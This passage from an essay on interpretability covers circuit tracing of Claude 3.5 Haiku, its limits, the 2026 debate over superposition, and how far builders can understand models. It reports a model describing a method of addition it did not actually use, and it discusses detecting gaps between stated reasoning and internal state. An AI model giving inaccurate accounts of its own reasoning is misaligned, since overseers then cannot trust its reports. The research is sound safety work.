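This remainder differs from most of the earlier cases of ignorance because there may be nothing about these errors for a designer to understand beyond the numbers, much as Hill suspected about networks in general. But the errors still matter to a designer who needs a guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for claims about what typically happens instead of the worst case.

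*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever its source. It cites later uses of the approach by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). As with the seL4 kernel, the people who benefit most from such a proof are probably those who had to find the explanation that made it possible.

### Tracing an answer through a language model

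Nobody has a comparable explanation of a whole language model. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic instead try to explain one answer at a time. Many of a language model's nodes respond to several things that seem unrelated, so the researchers build a stand-in for the model that is easier to read:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's ordinary layers. It is made of *features*, which are artificial nodes that they train so that only a few are active at once.
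2. They look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a particular prompt, they add a correction wherever the stand-in differs from the model, and copy the model's attention patterns unchanged. The stand-in then produces exactly the same output as the model.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one:

   effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

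5. They delete whatever has little effect, group similar features by hand, and draw a diagram of the rest.
6. They change the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether it reacts as the diagram predicts.

How closely a stand-in matches the original model depends heavily on the corrections in step 3. Without them, the best stand-in for a small model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time, in a test that left out the easiest words. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports similar results from outside Anthropic.

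Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. The diagram suggested that it did some of both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", but a direct path also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

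The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model produced "Sacramento", which is good evidence for the two-step path. The experiment also let the researchers answer a what-if question about the inside of the model, which OpenAI's tests could not have done for GPT-4o.

Some results contradicted what the builders expected. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were often active before the second line began, and that the model built the line towards one of them. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

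Asking the model how it worked could not replace this work. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5, then combined these to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from texts that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

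### What the diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even in these they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic says that understanding the diagram for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

Ameisen and colleagues could make a diagram easier to read by deleting more of it, but the diagram then explained less. The results below are for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of what influences the diagram's important parts is included in the diagram.

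| Features and other items kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

With some practice, a person could probably keep 27 items in mind, but probably not 236, and even the longest list is incomplete. This is one of the clearest measurements of partial understanding, although a completeness score of 0.58 doesn't mean that a reader understands 58% of the model.

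The method also has gaps that keeping more items wouldn't fill. It copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram traced the model's answer, (B), to little more than a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers later found features that seemed to mark the correct option, but they could only guess how the model used them.

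In other cases, the corrections hide the explanation. When the model refused a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled spelling, almost everything in the diagram for the scrambled words was a correction that no one could interpret. The diagrams also leave out inactive features, although an answer sometimes depends on one feature having switched another off. The stand-in may also reach the same output as the model by a different route, so the researchers have to check every important step in the model itself.

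### Results from 2026

Researchers build stand-ins for a model because they think its own nodes are too tangled to study directly. According to the usual explanation, called *superposition*, a network that has to represent more concepts than it has nodes spreads each concept over many nodes, so each node helps represent several unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view, rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence and that most nodes can be understood on their own.

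Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of nodes in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, with positive and negative outputs counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of nodes in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

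Cammarata thinks that many nodes that seem to have unrelated jobs began with one job, which then spread to related ones. For example, one node first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A famous node in an image network responded to both cats and cars. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) says that Cammarata now traces this to a V shape they share.

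He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Some researchers were enthusiastic, but others weren't persuaded. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, disputes the claim. According to Newsroom America, Christopher Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

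Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because knowing what a node responds to isn't the same as knowing what the network does with it. If an answer depends on 20 nodes and each has an independent 90% chance of having one clear job, the chance that all 20 do is about 12%, by the same arithmetic Dijkstra used for the parts of a program. Even if all 20 did, someone would still have to work out how they combine. A 2024 post on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, raised the same problem of how researchers could get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model.

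Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with more evidence. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), deleting the weakest 92% of node activity in one type of language model raised the error by only 2.9%. This suggests that someone studying such a model can ignore most of its activity, at least on ordinary text. But testingthewaters, a pseudonymous blogger, points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. Activity that hardly matters on ordinary text could matter a lot in those situations, just as a propeller chart based on slow tests was a poor guide to fast ones.

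Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. According to the summary of the paper in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If that is correct, a model might describe some of its reasoning accurately and some of it inaccurately. The description of carrying the 1 would be an example of an inaccurate one. The builders would still need evidence from inside the model to tell which descriptions were accurate.

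### How much should the builders try to understand?

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei admitted how little AI developers understand their models and argued that they should try to understand much more, and soon. He compared the goal to a medical scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He reasoned that these systems would become too important to the economy and national security for people not to understand how they work.

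In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was moving away from complete reverse-engineering and towards specific problems on which it could measure progress. One such problem is finding "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state", as VandeHei and Allen quote DeepMind. The team could find a discrepancy, such as Claude saying it carried the 1 in an addition when it hadn't, without knowing how the rest of the model works.

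Other critics think that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that nobody should expect to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Lindsey and colleagues lend this some support by writing that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, mentions a common criticism that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple ones. It also mentions a test in which a popular method did worse.

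The argument from size is right that a complete account of a language model has to be long. The model contains a vast number of separate facts, and nothing else about it implies that Austin is the capital of Texas. But the builders could consult a long account a piece at a time, as readers do an encyclopaedia, if they could understand one part of the model without understanding all the others. The engineers of seL4 arranged their code with this in mind, whereas nobody arranges a network's weights. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths working in parallel on almost every prompt, so even a simple answer may involve many parts.

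How much understanding the builders need also depends on what they want to show. One good example is enough to show that a model sometimes reasons in a certain way, and circuit tracing has provided several, but showing that a model never does something dangerous requires ruling out every mechanism that could produce the danger. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because they could easily have missed a problem. The modest aims therefore seem right for now, but they are no substitute for what Amodei wanted. Testing alone may not be enough either. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of models at Anthropic, wrote that it was becoming "really hard" to audit them and that new techniques would be necessary.

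Been Kim, another researcher at Google DeepMind, wants instead to teach people at least some of what a network has learned. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system. Kim had grandmasters solve puzzles that illustrated AlphaZero's ideas, rather than explaining the ideas in words. The players got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas explicitly, although it was hard to tell how completely.
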